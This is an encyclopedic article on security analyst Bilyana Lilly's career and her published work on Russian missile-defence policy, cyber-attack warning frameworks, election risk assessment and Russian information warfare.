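# Bilyana Lilly: career and writings on Russian information warfare, cybersecurity and AI

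## Education and career, from arms control to cybersecurity strategy

Bilyana Lilly is a Bulgarian-born security analyst and author, and an associate director at the consulting firm Accenture. She started in nuclear arms control, wrote a book on Russia's dispute with the United States over missile defence, and moved to Russian cyber operations while studying for a doctorate at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation. She then went into cybersecurity consulting and published a study, *Russian Information Warfare* (2022), and a novel, *Digital Mindhunters* (2024).

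Information warfare, the subject of both those books, is a state's combined use of hacking, propaganda and political pressure to weaken or steer another country, often without open fighting. A cyber operation is an action against computers or networks to spy, steal, disrupt or destroy. An influence operation is an organised, often covert, effort to change what a foreign public believes or does. It often relies on disinformation (false or misleading content spread to deceive). In a hack-and-leak operation, attackers steal private material and publish it to do political damage. Throughout her work, Lilly writes about two kinds of target, political infrastructure (the parties, campaigns, election bodies and voting systems through which a democracy chooses its government) and critical infrastructure (the systems a society cannot do without, such as power, water, hospitals and transport).

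Most public information about Lilly's career comes from short biographies that conferences, institutes and booksellers have published. The wording is nearly the same in each, presumably because Lilly supplied the text. The biographies agree on the main employers but give almost no dates. Many of the available dates come from *Advisor at NightDragon and Cyber chair at the Warsaw Security Forum*, an unofficial copy of Lilly's LinkedIn page from late 2023, so they are also self-reported.

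### First posts and degrees

Lilly lived in Bulgaria until she was about 19. She first worked on nuclear disarmament, nuclear terrorism and missile defence at the United Nations in Geneva, as she told Brandon Karpf in The CyberWire's podcast episode *Digital Mindhunters* (2024). Her biographies don't give a title or dates for that post.

She holds a master's degree with distinction in Russian and East European studies from Oxford and another in international affairs from the Graduate Institute of International and Development Studies in Geneva. Warsaw Security Forum's *Bilyana Lilly*, a profile from her RAND years, lists both. Later biographies mention three master's degrees without naming the third. It may be from RAND's graduate school, which offers a master's degree as well as the doctorate. The timing would fit, but this is a guess.

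Before RAND, Lilly also held two jobs in Washington. At the Eurasia Foundation, she designed frameworks for monitoring and evaluating projects, and assessed how well development projects in Russia were working. As an associate at the Brookings Institution, she covered US security strategy, NATO's policy toward emerging powers, and populism in Europe.

### The missile-defence book

Lilly's *Russian Foreign Policy toward Missile Defense* came out on 21 August 2014. The dispute behind it was over interceptors, missiles that shoot down other missiles. The United States left the treaty limiting such systems in 2001–2002, and from 2006 it planned to put interceptors in Eastern Europe. Washington presented them as protection against Iran, but Moscow objected that they threatened Russia's nuclear deterrent.

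In the book, Lilly argues that security concerns do not wholly explain the Russian objections, contrary to what Moscow claimed under Putin. She draws on more than 2,000 primary sources and on interviews with Russian and NATO officials, including a Russian deputy defence minister and a deputy foreign minister. She starts with the military question, and the Russian scholar Aleksandr Chekov (2015) sets out her reasoning in *«Противоракетность» в российско-американских отношениях* (roughly, "The missile-defence factor in Russian–American relations"), a review for a Moscow journal. Lilly finds that the planned European system could not threaten Russia's arsenal of intercontinental missiles, given the capabilities and location of Russia's forces, and that Russia had plenty of countermeasures to defeat the system if it grew.

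A military threat that small could not explain how vehemently Russia objected, so Lilly looks for political reasons. The interceptors offended Russia's idea of itself as a great power because NATO was building a major system in Europe, close to Russia's borders, and Moscow had no say in it. They were also useful in domestic politics, because a public that believed it was surrounded by enemies was more likely to want a strong leader and accept the cost of military modernisation. Lilly cites polls in which, from the later 2000s, an overwhelming majority of Russians rated missile defence in Europe a greater danger than Iran's nuclear programme or North Korea's nuclear weapons.

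Lilly's main evidence for the political reading is that Russian policy was inconsistent. The Kremlin kept proposing to build defences jointly with the West while threatening to retaliate if the West built them. A government worried only about its deterrent would have had less reason to do both. The book's chapters also follow how the mix of motives shifted, from prestige and cooperation in 2000–2003 to a sense of encirclement in 2004–2008 and then domestic forces in 2009–2014.

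Chekov calls the thesis well founded but says Lilly's calculation leaves out the case in which Russia has already lost much of its arsenal to a first strike and is firing back with what remains. Even a modest defence could matter against those few missiles, as Russian experts had repeatedly pointed out. This objection weakens the first step of the argument, that Russian fears were exaggerated, but has less effect on the book's main conclusion, which is only that security was not the whole explanation. Chekov also thinks Lilly understates the importance of the European sites by ranking them alongside other irritants, such as plans to bring Ukraine and Georgia into NATO, when it was the sites that led Russia to threaten a specifically military response. He notes that many specialists in both countries already held the general view, though nobody had tried to prove it systematically. He most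 warmly praises the enormous number of Russian-language sources and wishes other foreign experts would work the same way.

Lilly kept this way of working in her later books, along with her interest in what the Kremlin gains politically from a confrontation. For *Russian Information Warfare* she again used primary sources, this time including Bulgarian ones, and travelled to countries near Russia to interview government officials and intelligence officers, some of whom described unpublished cases. She says interviews were more necessary than in arms control, where the treaties were old and the literature already existed, because cybersecurity changes so fast that "you have to talk to people" to keep up.

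### The doctorate at RAND

Lilly joined RAND in September 2016 and was a fellow there until 2021, according to the copied LinkedIn page. Her fellowship was at the Pardee RAND Graduate School, which awarded her a PhD in policy analysis. The school is part of RAND, and its students earn their fellowships by working on RAND projects. According to the encyclopedia article *Frederick S. Pardee RAND Graduate School*, they begin as apprentices on interdisciplinary teams and gradually take on more responsibility and independence. They can apply to join current projects for public, private or non-profit clients, so a student may write for a government department well before finishing the thesis.

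The school is now called the RAND School of Public Policy. The change followed approval to offer a master's degree in technology policy and to teach all its programmes in Washington, according to a later version of the article, *RAND School of Public Policy*. The school still emphasises practice. In an interview with RAND (2026), its dean, Nancy Staudt, stressed "the applied skills to hit the ground running".

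Under the arrangement, Lilly led project teams and co-wrote reports while still a student. The early Warsaw profile lists her topics as Russian cyber threat actors, information warfare, election cybersecurity, military mobilisation, machine learning for text analysis, nuclear capabilities and NATO cybersecurity, among others. She still worked on nuclear weapons, but cyber subjects now outnumbered them. Her change of field was complete by the time of Lilly (2020), *Bringing order through CHAOS*, an article on Russian cyber operations and disinformation that she signed as a RAND author the day before the US presidential election. She stayed on as a part-time adjunct researcher from 2021.

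### Consulting

After the fellowship, Lilly moved to the private sector. She was a manager in the financial cybersecurity practice at Deloitte, the accounting and consulting firm, where, according to FDD's *Dr. Bilyana Lilly*, she "delivered solutions to clients in the financial and technology sectors". None of the biographies gives dates for the job. She most likely held it between the end of the RAND fellowship in 2021 and October 2022, by which time she had another employer.

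Lilly worked at the Krebs Stamos Group, a consultancy founded by Christopher Krebs, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. She was its director of security intelligence and geostrategy, according to the Carnegie Endowment's notice for Lilly and Wilde's *Russian Information Warfare* (2022), an online conversation about the book. She advised executives and government and military leaders on ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays), intelligence about hackers, and disinformation. She also advised them on artificial intelligence, two years before the novel.

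In January 2023 Lilly set up her own advisory practice, covering cybersecurity and geopolitical risk. Her BookBaby biography, *About the Author*, lists the White House, US military commands and Fortune 500 companies among her clients, but does not describe the work or identify the firm through which she did it. The CyberWire still introduced her as a chief executive in December 2024.

By March 2025 she was at Accenture. *Dr. Bilyana Lilly's Biography*, a speaker's note from about that time, describes her as an associate director in the cyber strategy practice who was building up the firm's ability to advise on geopolitics as part of its cybersecurity work. Such advice covers which governments might attack a client's networks and why, as well as how to defend them. She has since taken on more work with particular clients. According to SC World's *Dr Bilyana Lilly*, online by late August 2026,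 she steers Accenture's cybersecurity work for several critical infrastructure companies and advises executives and boards on subjects that include information warfare and AI. The programme for *Afternoon Keynote* (2026), a talk on 25 June, also gives her title as associate director. There is no public sign that she has changed posts since August 2026.

The biographies differ on how senior Lilly's earlier jobs were. SC World says she "led practices" at both Krebs Stamos and Deloitte, while FDD and the Warsaw forum list her as a director at Krebs Stamos and a manager at Deloitte. The specific titles are safer to rely on. The 2025 speaker's note doesn't mention Krebs Stamos.

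### Advisory posts

Alongside these jobs, Lilly has taken on several part-time roles. She became an adviser to the venture capital firm NightDragon in November 2023 and sits on the advisory board of RunSafe Security, a cybersecurity company. She is also an adjunct fellow of the Center on Cyber and Technology Innovation at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute.

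Her full title at another Washington body, the Institute for Security and Technology, is adjunct senior policy advisor for critical infrastructure security and resilience, according to the institute's *Dr. Bilyana Lilly*. Other biographies shorten it. Her connection to RAND is less clear. A 2025 profile, Warsaw Security Forum's *Bilyana Lilly*, calls her an adjunct researcher at RAND in its heading and an Accenture associate director in its text. Both can be true, since the RAND role was part-time, but SC World's fuller 2026 list of her roles doesn't include RAND.

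### The Warsaw Security Forum and the Cyber War Forum

The Warsaw Security Forum is an annual conference on European and transatlantic security. Lilly first took part through its New Security Leaders Program, which runs in parallel with the main event, and later became chair of one of the conference's tracks. The forum calls it the Democratic Resilience Track. Other sources give the track different names, though the post is almost certainly the same. It is the "cyber track" in OODA Loop's *Dr. Bilyana Lilly on Russian Information Warfare and Navigating Future Risks* (2024), the "Cyber Resilience Track" at the Institute for Security and Technology, and the "digital resilience track" in RH-ISAC's *Fireside Chat with Dr. Bilyana Lilly* (2026), the notice for a keynote to a cybersecurity association of retail and hospitality companies.

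It is less clear when Lilly became chair of the track. The LinkedIn copy gives December 2022, but the forum's early profile lists Lilly as both chair and a Pardee fellow, a status that ended in 2021. Someone may have updated the profile's heading and left the old text underneath.

Lilly and Black Hat jointly hosted the newer Cyber War Forum. Black Hat is a series of cybersecurity conferences that began in 1997 and is best known for public talks in which researchers demonstrate hacks. In June, Black Hat (2026) listed the forum among the new events for its August conference in Las Vegas. SC World gives Lilly's title as global chair, although the invitation refers to a group of chairs from cybersecurity, defence and critical infrastructure.

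The closed-door meeting took place on 5 August 2026. Black Hat's *Cyber War Forum at BH USA* (2026), the invitation, put attendance at about 60 senior figures from government, defence, national security and critical infrastructure organisations. Places ran out and a waiting list opened. Participants had to follow the Chatham House Rule, under which they may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it, and they could not pitch products. Without these rules, a power company executive would be unlikely to describe a weakness in the company's network, because the press might attribute the remark to the company or other participants might try to sell a fix.

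The agenda followed a cyber conflict from beginning to end. It opened with detection and warning, covering which signs to look for, how to share intelligence and how to prepare. It then turned to the decisions that governments and companies would have to take and coordinate while under attack, and ended with restoring operations and keeping the public's trust. Black Hat promised attendees a "Cyber War Readiness Playbook" of the group's conclusions and recommendations. The event's forerunner was Cyber War Connect Europe, a London meeting in May 2026 whose participants included people from NATO's cyber defence centre and the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence research institute.

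### The Foreign Ministry's denunciation

Many of Lilly's biographies since 2023 state that Russia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has denounced her. None gives the date, wording or occasion, and no original statement by the ministry has been found in English or Russian. The claim may well be accurate, since the ministry often criticises foreign analysts, but the biographies are so far the only source for it.

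In a separate measure on 6 December 2023, Russia's Justice Ministry added RAND to its list of "undesirable" organisations, which banned its activities in Russia and exposed its staff to the risk of prison there, as The Moscow Times' *Russia Outlaws U.S.-Based RAND Corporation as 'Undesirable'* (2023) reported. The ministry gave no reason. Lilly was an adjunct researcher at RAND at the time, but the designation came from a different ministry and targeted the institution.

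Several biographies say that a Russian soldier once chased her. The detailed account is Lilly's own, given to The CyberWire. She said she got a pass to a large Russian military exhibition by phoning colonels in Moscow from her office at two in the morning. At one stand she photographed a touchscreen showing Russia's military leadership. A soldier seized her phone, she grbbed it back and ran, and he ran after her. An American general who was also visiting then took her back to the stand and complained to the soldier's superior. Lilly did not name the general because she had not asked his permission. She later used the episode in the opening of her novel.

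## Research at RAND on warning of cyberattacks and protecting elections

Most of Lilly's published work at RAND deals with how to see a cyberattack coming early enough to act on it. She wrote these studies in teams, four of them with the RAND researcher Quentin Hodgson. In two more papers, she and Joe Cheravitch asked whether Russia had the people and technology to sustain its cyber operations.

### Indications and warning

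*Applying Indications and Warning Frameworks to Cyber Incidents* (2019) starts from a common complaint among NATO agencies and member governments that they mostly dealt with cyberattacks after the event. Lilly wrote the paper with Lillian Ablon, Hodgson and Adam Moore for a conference run by NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn. At least two academic reviewers assessed each conference paper without knowing who had written it, according to NATO CCDCOE's *11th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2019).

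INSA (2018), a US nonprofit that brings intelligence agencies and companies together, found that many organisations focused too narrowly on threats and techniques they already knew, and so set the wrong priorities for their security spending. Governments also had no accepted method for doing better. Lilly and her co-authors proposed adapting indications and warning, an intelligence method that watches for agreed signs that an attack is being prepared.

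US intelligence agencies have worked on methods for warning of attacks since the Second World War, to avoid another Pearl Harbor. An army can hardly invade without first moving fuel and troops towards the border, so analysts list the necessary preparations in advance and keep checking for them. The best-known versions come from Cynthia Grabo, a former senior intelligence analyst, and Jonathan Lockwood, whose technique has analysts compare possible futures and look for events that point to one of them. Hackers' preparations are harder to see, and once a network sensor detects something, there may be very little time to respond. Lilly and her co-authors therefore wanted analysts to monitor political developments as well as computer networks.

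A RAND paper for NATO from the same year, Ablon, Binnendijk and colleagues' *Operationalizing Cyberspace as a Military Domain* (2019), sets out the method in six steps. Lilly, Ablon and Hodgson worked on both papers; the other authors of this one were Anika Binnendijk, Sasha Romanosky, David Senty and Julia Thompson. The steps are:

1. Decide which assets the organisation cannot do without.
2. Keep a current list of the attackers most likely to have the ability, intent and access to harm them.
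3. Write scenarios of how those attackers might proceed.
4. Break each scenario down into signs that someone could observe.
5. Find at least one regularly updated source of data for each sign.
6. Agree who does what when a sign appears, and practise it.

The team adapted these from the seven steps in INSA's *A Framework for Cyber Indications and Warning* (2018), which a working group from companies including Deloitte and Goldman Sachs wrote. INSA put planning countermeasures before collecting data. The RAND team reversed the order, since rehearsing a response to a sign is of little use if nobody is monitoring for it.

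The first step is there because NATO's networks record about 550 million suspicious events a day, more than analysts can investigate. Most of the originality is in the fourth step. Some signs are technical, such as the email address an attacker used to register a web domain. Others are operational, such as money flowing to a hacking unit, or strategic, such as an approaching election. Ablon and colleagues point out that North Korean cyber operations increased after announcements of a proposal for stricter UN sanctions, so talk of new sanctions could serve as a sign. They also cite research by Kenneth Geers, of the security company Comodo, who saw malware detections jump before the 2018 elections in Turkey and Russia, and in 13 American swing states before that year's midterms. Signs like these are useful for deciding when to put more people on shift, but they are far too broad to identify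 individual malicious emails.

The conference paper tests its framework on the campaign of 14 November 2018, which it attributes to the Russian group APT29. The attackers sent spear-phishing emails (messages written to trick particular recipients) to US government agencies, think tanks and businesses. The campaign came eight days after the midterms, so defenders needed to stay alert after the vote. The authors already knew when and how the attack had come when they applied the framework, which makes the right signs much easier to pick out. The case is therefore weak evidence that analysts would have raised the alarm on 13 November.

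The NATO paper also acknowledges that scenarios cover only the attacks defenders can imagine, and that some past attacks probably went unnoticed, so nobody can learn from them. When it was written, most of the signs available to analysts came from attacks that had already happened. INSA's original criticism therefore still partly applies to the method.

The paper also considers how NATO could put into practice its 2016 decision to declare cyberspace a domain of military operations, alongside land, sea and air. One of the alliance's two strategic commands had asked RAND for advice on this. The authors use NATO's defences against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as a precedent. The alliance recognised that threat in 1991 but had no dedicated battalion until 2003. Most of the progress came after the attacks of 11 September 2001. NATO built the unit around the Czech army,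 which had outperformed US forces at detecting nerve agents in the Gulf War, and tested prototype teams in seven exercises within about a year. For cyberspace, the authors recommend that NATO again rely on exercises and on members with special skills. They accept that the comparison is imperfect, because cyberspace has no geography and private industry is better prepared for it than armies are.

The improvement also depended on members wanting it. Of the 80 national policy documents that the RAND team reviewed, 50 made stronger cyber defence an official aim, but fewer than half of the member states had published strategies calling for specific improvements. Four years later, warning was still lacking in at least one area, terrorist cyberattacks. MITRE's *Using Intent Based Indications and Warning to Prevent Terrorist Cyber Attacks* (2023) criticises that year's US cybersecurity strategy for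 addressing terrorists' online money and content but providing no way to spot their cyberattacks in advance.

### SWARM

*Rand's Scalable Warning and Resilience Model (Swarm)* (2021), a 114-page report by Lilly, Moore, Hodgson and Daniel Weishoff, turned the method into a procedure that a single organisation could follow. The model deals with state-sponsored attackers but doesn't assume that the defender has classified information, according to *Enhancing Defenders' Predictive Power in Cyberspace*, a summary on the cybersecurity research site SoS-VO. This is a large departure from older warning methods, which governments designed for analysts with access to secret intelligence.

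The organisation first chooses the intrusion sets most likely to target it. An intrusion set is a group of attacks with shared tools and habits, attributed to one actor. A think tank that writes about Russia would put APT29 near the top of its list after the 2018 campaign, while a bank might worry more about North Korea. The organisation then focuses its intelligence collection on those few intrusion sets, reading technical reports about them and following the political events that tend to precede the attacks.

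The next step is threat modelling, in which analysts set out how each group usually works, from the first email to the theft of data. The NATO paper had already suggested a tool for this, ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' known techniques that the nonprofit MITRE maintains. Finally, friendly testers use the same techniques on the organisation's network and record which ones the defences stop, only detect or miss. The testers imitate only the chosen group, whereas an ordinary penetration test looks for any way in. This lets a small security team fix the weaknesses that matter most to it.

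This last stage is useful even if the warning never comes, because the organisation has still closed some of the security holes that the attacker would have used. The procedure depends on choosing the right groups and on those groups keeping their habits. An attacker who borrows another group's tools, or has an AI system imitate its methods, could get past defences tuned to different methods. The political signs should be more reliable, since a government's reasons for spying on a think tank don't depend on which software its hackers use.

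The authors tried the model on attacks against RAND itself. RAND describes this as a test of the model's effectiveness, and SoS-VO as a case study of how early warning could help defenders protect their systems. Neither description includes the number of attacks anticipated, attacks missed or false alarms. Without those figures, the trial is better evidence that an organisation can carry out the procedure than that the procedure predicts attacks.

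RAND is also an unusual organisation to test the model on. It employs people who study Russian hackers and publishes on subjects that foreign governments care about, so political events are probably better predictors of attacks on RAND than of attacks on a hospital or a water company. The authors also assessed their own model at their own employer. A harder test would have several organisations write down their warnings in advance, and would compare their record with that of similar organisations that didn't use the model.

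### Ranking the risks to an election

*Securing U.S. Elections* (2022) offers a method for assessing weak points that officials can apply to their own election systems. American states run their own elections, with different equipment and different divisions of responsibility, so a single national list of weak points would fit few of them. Lilly wrote the paper with Hodgson, Edward Chan, Elizabeth Bodine-Baron, Bryan Boling, Benjamin Boudreaux and Andrew Lohn. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, funded the work.

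The method divides an election system into five components: voter registration, pollbooks (the lists poll workers use to check voters in), voting machines, tabulation equipment and official websites. An attack on any of them may expose data, alter it or make it unavailable. For each combination of component and effect, officials rate the likelihood that an attack would succeed, the scale of its impact and its severity.

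The method rates the likelihood of an attack using fault tree analysis, a technique from engineering. Officials write the bad outcome at the top of a diagram and work down through everything that would have to go wrong to produce it. For example, the outcome might be an attack that alters the totals in a county's tabulation equipment. The attacker would have to get into the equipment, by either tampering with a memory card or corrupting the manufacturer's software update, and also escape a check of the results afterwards. On an invented scale from 1 (an amateur) to 4 (the best state hackers), the card might require skill 2, the update 4 and escaping the check 3.

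The attacker can choose the easier way in but can't avoid the check, so the skill required is max(min(2, 4), 3) = 3. The diagram also shows where money would help. Securing the memory cards so that tampering with them required skill 4 would raise the overall skill required to 4. If the county dropped its check of the results, it would fall to 2. Officials then compare that figure with the skill of the attackers they expect to face, since a 3 keeps out amateurs but not a capable intelligence service.

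The scale of the attack depends on whether it could affect a single location, a jurisdiction or an entire state. This one could affect a jurisdiction, because the equipment serves one county. Severity is the extent to which an attack would stop officials from carrying out the election. The Sociable's *Integrity attacks on voting machines, tabulation would have severe consequences* (2022) reported that altering data in voting machines and tabulation equipment ranked highest in severity. The attack would therefore be difficult and limited in reach but have very serious consequences, so the county has good reason to protect its check of the results before it spends anything on its website.

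The likelihood rating measures how difficult an attack would be to carry out. Officials have to judge separately whether anyone wants to attempt it. The severity rating is also narrower than its name suggests. According to the report, attacks might also damage public confidence in an election. A fake result on an official website could do that without changing any votes.

Lilly's biographies say that the Department of Homeland Security uses such a framework in all 50 states, but there is no public confirmation of this. RAND's description of the study says that the method is meant to assist state and local officials, but doesn't name a state that has adopted it. The closest match is the Election Risk Profile Tool, which CISA and the federal Election Assistance Commission released before the 2020 election. Security Magazine describes it as a way for state and local officials to assess the risks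 to each part of their infrastructure and decide what to fix first. The RAND team's method is very similar, and the tool may have drawn on an early version of it, but neither source mentions a connection. Even if it did, the tool is available to officials in every state but not necessarily used in all of them.

### Russia's cyber forces

Lilly and Cheravitch published both of their papers in 2020. The first, *The Past, Present, and Future of Russia's Cyber Strategy and Forces*, is about doctrine and the units that carry it out. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Understanding Russia’s Cyber Strategy* (2021) cites Lilly and Cheravitch in a passage on how visible Russian operations are. China and the United States have mostly used cyber operations for quiet espionage or sabotage, while Russian operations have often deliberately drawn immediate attention.

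The second paper, a chapter in Ertan, Floyd and colleagues' *Cyber Threats and NATO 2030* (2020), is about what those forces lack. Its authors claim only moderate confidence in their judgements because every state keeps its cyber programmes secret. They begin with spending in 2015, when the United States planned to spend almost $17 billion, partly on its Cyber Command, and Moscow reportedly responded with as much as $250 million. That comparison exaggerates the gap because the American figure is for the whole military intelligence budget. A Russian IT firm's 2017 estimate is more useful. It put Russia's cyber budget at less than 5% of the American level and its cyber manpower at slightly over 10%.

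Cheravitch and Lilly think emigration is the biggest problem. In a 2018 survey, as many as 65% of Russian IT specialists planned to work abroad for better pay, although most meant to come back. An industry leader warned the prime minister in 2020 that Russia could lose 10,000 to 15,000 specialists within a year. Only 15% of the 25,000 graduates of IT programmes were ready to start work without more training.

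The armed forces struggled to attract those who stayed. From 2013 the military set up "science units" for technically gifted conscripts, some of whom complained of inept officers, lectures on Stalin and days spent moving furniture. At one large technological university, a former KGB instructor taught a compulsory course on "psychotronic warfare" that presented social media as a weapon for destroying Russia. Most engineering students disliked it. The information security students were happier, because the university's ties with the FSB, the domestic security service, brought them internships and jobs.

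Attempts to build a technology industry also disappointed. In 2010, then-president Dmitry Medvedev launched the Skolkovo innovation centre as a Russian Silicon Valley with room for 50,000 specialists. Corruption soon set in, and by 2020 the centre's own chairman called the comparison "inappropriate and even absurd". The agencies meanwhile wasted some of the talent they had. Researchers at the security firm Check Point found that Russian hacking teams didn't share code and spent years building similar tools in parallel. When the authorities arrested several FSB cyber officers in late 2016, a leading theory was that they had leaked information about hacking by the FSB's rival, the military intelligence service GRU.

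Russian agencies get around these shortages by recruiting or coercing criminal hackers and by stealing tools they can't build. The destructive NotPetya attack of 2017 used a tool widely attributed to the US National Security Agency. The agencies also put a lot of effort into influence operations, which need fewer skilled programmers. One of the longest-running campaigns on social media used little more than single-use accounts and simple forgeries.

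Cheravitch and Lilly therefore expected espionage, influence operations and the occasional brazen attack on critical infrastructure to continue as before. But in an open war with NATO, which they considered highly unlikely, they thought the shortages would probably prevent Russia from keeping up many attacks at once while also defending its own networks. They also expected the shortages to make it hard for Russia to keep pace in quantum computing and artificial intelligence, where it was already behind.

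Some of their recommendations follow from the emigration figures. Many young programmers hope to work in the West, so indicting Russian hackers, who then can't safely travel there, may deter others from joining the security services. Sanctions on hardware and software could slow research, but might also hurt private firms with no state connections and push Moscow closer to Beijing. The authors also advise Western agencies to think carefully before using their most sophisticated malware, because Russia may capture and reuse it.

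The invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 partly tested the argument, though against a country outside NATO. Sherman (2025), in *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power*, recalls that many Western observers expected all-out cyberattacks. There was no decisive display of cyber power, which is roughly what one would expect from a force short of people and tools. Irina Borogan and Andrei Soldatov, in a study for CEPA, a Washington research institute, also describe Russia's cyber forces as heavily dependent on private companies for training, recruitment and technology, much as Cheravitch and Lilly had.

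But other explanations fit the same outcome. *Russia’s cyber future connected at the waist to Soviet military industrial complex*, a trade-press article on the CEPA study, leaves open whether Ukraine's defenders beat the attacks or Russian leaders hindered their own specialists. Wilde (2022), the Carnegie analyst who discussed Lilly's book with her, looks to doctrine instead. Moscow thinks in terms of "information confrontation", which includes psychological as well as technical effects, so Western analysts may be measuring its performance by a standard it doesn't use. Cheravitch and Lilly had noticed the same approach but treated it partly as a way of coping with scarce talent. The outcome of the war doesn't show which explanation is right, because each would lead to fewer spectacular attacks than the West expected.

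Cheravitch and Lilly's forecast for operations short of war with NATO has held up better. The US intelligence assessment for 2025, quoted in Modern Diplomacy's *Russian Cyberwarfare Doctrine and America’s Counterstrategy* (2026), still calls Russia a "persistent counterintelligence and cyber-attack threat". Their forecast about new technology looks weaker. In *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, Dickson says Moscow is integrating AI and quantum computing into its cyber capabilities. Cheravitch and Lilly were mostly thinking of a race to develop such technologies, but a country can lose that race and still use AI that others have built.

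## The book "Russian Information Warfare"

In *Russian Information Warfare: Assault on Democracies in the Cyber Wild West*, which the Naval Institute Press published on 15 September 2022, Lilly asks under what conditions Russia uses particular cyber operations against political infrastructure, which parts of an election it targets, what it hopes to gain, and how far the operations achieve its aims. The RAND election study rated how hard an attack would be but left officials to judge whether anyone would want to attempt it, a question Lilly takes up in the book.

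The book grew out of her doctorate. In November 2020, Lilly announced that the research would come out as a dissertation and a book "in the next few months", but the book took almost two years. A reviewer at Arcadia Pod, whom the publisher quotes, says Lilly herself describes it as an academic paper turned into a full book. According to an endorsement by RAND's president, Michael Rich, she finished it before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so it doesn't draw on the invasion as evidence.

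Lilly starts from Russian doctrine, which treats hacking and propaganda as one activity. *Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Wilde, 2022) quotes a 2011 Russian defence ministry document that defines information war as a conflict between states. Its aims include damaging computer systems, undermining political and economic systems, and carrying out mass psychological campaigns. In this view, peace and war are two ends of a scale, and a state can spend years between them. Lilly therefore studies each hack alongside Russia's other activities at the time, which in some cases included protests, assassinations and coup plots.

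### How Lilly compares the cases

Lilly calls her framework CHAOS, for "Cyber, Hype, and Associated OperationS". For each case she draws a timeline with several layers. One layer shows the known stages of the most effective hack. Another shows how many articles about the main candidates or parties appeared each day in Russian state media available in the target country. The third covers Russia's other actions over the same period, which she sorts into four categories: political (such as an official's speech), economic (a cancelled delivery of goods), social (a street protest) and military (a deployment of troops). The social category also includes leaks that clearly help Moscow but that nobody has traced to it. Lilly then adds the target country's countermeasures and outside events, such as summits, that could have affected Russian decisions.

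Lilly's count leaves out trolls and bots, even though they were a large part of the American case. Social media companies released detailed databases of Russian activity in the 2016 US election, but such data are hard to compile for Bulgaria or Montenegro. State media are public everywhere, so she can measure them the same way in each country.

By 2020 she had applied CHAOS to two elections and planned to add a dozen more cases. The book covers seven cases, according to Rich, although Journal of Cyber Policy's *Book Review* counts eight. They come from NATO countries and include the 2016 US election, the hacking of the German parliament and the 2017 French presidential election. The reviewer describes them as the highest-impact Russian campaigns of recent years.

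Lilly used Bulgarian sources to research Russian influence over journalists and senior politicians in Bulgaria, which few American analysts could have done. She told The CyberWire that she had long heard rumours of this influence. She then confirmed them in these sources, which described people who had studied in Russia or taken Russian money. Her interviews are harder to verify than her count of Sputnik articles, because other researchers can't easily check what an intelligence officer told her in private.

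### The French presidential election of 2017

Lilly's 2020 account of the French case covers the period from the campaign to the days after the result. In the runoff, Moscow clearly favoured Marine Le Pen, who was sympathetic to Russia, over Emmanuel Macron, who was not. Actors associated with the Russian government ran a propaganda campaign against Macron and, Lilly judges, probably launched a series of cyber operations against his campaign.

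Two hours before the candidates' final televised debate, forged documents appeared online that purported to show Macron had an offshore bank account. The claim spread on social media but was soon discredited. Data from the Macron campaign also leaked, and American white supremacists and similar groups, whose aims happened to match Moscow's, did much to spread it. Lilly found Russia's role in the leak less clear than in the American case.

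The French edition of Sputnik, a Russian state news outlet, was markedly hostile to Macron and favourable to Le Pen. It published more about both candidates as the election approached, and its coverage peaked on the day of each round and the two days after. But the leak made up only a small part of this coverage. Lilly attributes that partly to strong media ethics in France and government policies against such reporting. She thinks measures by French agencies and the campaign itself may also have limited the leak's spread on social media.

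After Macron won, Sputnik published even more about the two candidates than it had before the vote, including stories about low turnout, damaged and stolen ballots, and protests against the result. Lilly thinks the purpose was to make people distrust the election and democratic institutions.

The American case also began with a hack of a political target, the Democratic National Committee (DNC). This time the stolen documents were central to the propaganda. In October and early November 2016, a large share of Sputnik's articles about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump referred to them. Coverage rose again after the vote, and some articles portrayed Clinton as a weak candidate who lacked her own party's support.

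### Patterns across the cases

Lilly drew three tentative conclusions from these two elections. First, the main hacks were hack-and-leak operations against campaigns and parties, and Russian hackers did not compromise critical election infrastructure in either country, because the aim was mostly psychological. Second, groups with no proven link to Russia can do much of the spreading of leaked material. Third, Russia's campaign continues after election day, especially if Moscow's preferred candidate loses.

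The third conclusion rests partly on weak evidence. News outlets write more about the candidates around an election and about the winner afterwards. Lilly compares Sputnik's output only with its output on other dates, so some of the increase may be ordinary news coverage. A count of articles in *Le Monde* over the same weeks would show how much of it is. The content of the articles is better evidence than their number, since stories about stolen ballots aren't a normal part of covering a new president.

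In Bulgaria, attackers struck the website of the Central Election Commission on 25 October 2015, the day of local elections and a national referendum. They used a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with traffic until it stops working. The company that ran the site counted more than 530 million requests, according to the Bulgarian government's *"Information services" handles unprecedented hacker attack* (2015). Other state websites that mattered to the election came under attack later that day.

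The head of the Bulgarian police's cybercrime section later named Fancy Bear, a group tied to Russian military intelligence, as the main suspect. The Russian embassy firmly denied it (Bulgarian National Radio, *Russian embassy in Sofia denies intervention by Russian hackers in 2015 vote*). Rosen Plevneliev, president at the time of the attack, said he had received an official report that blamed an organisation based in Russia, and that the same organisation had attacked the German parliament (Bulgarian National Radio, *Rosen Plevneliev with report on Russian cyber attack during local elections*). If he and the police official are right, Russian hackers sometimes attack the bodies that run elections, and the pattern from France and the United States is only one of several. The attack was also conspicuous and left no stolen documents to publish, so its purpose must have been different, perhaps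 to embarrass the authorities on the day.

### Recommended defences

Lilly recommends collecting more information about Russian cyber operations, strengthening cyber defences, and getting news organisations to agree on standards for stories that may come from foreign propagandists. Her cases most directly support the last recommendation, because the French press gave the Macron leak little attention while the DNC documents got a great deal. But the two leaks also differed in content and timing, so journalists' restraint can't explain the whole difference.

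The *Journal of Cyber Policy* reviewer doubts that the recommendations can work in the United States because, in the reviewer's opinion, one of the two main parties urgently needs to pretend that the threat doesn't exist. A country can't easily fight an information war without admitting that it is in one. Voluntary standards are especially vulnerable to this problem, because an outlet that thinks the Russian threat is a partisan invention has no reason to adopt them, and a single outlet is enough to make a leak public.

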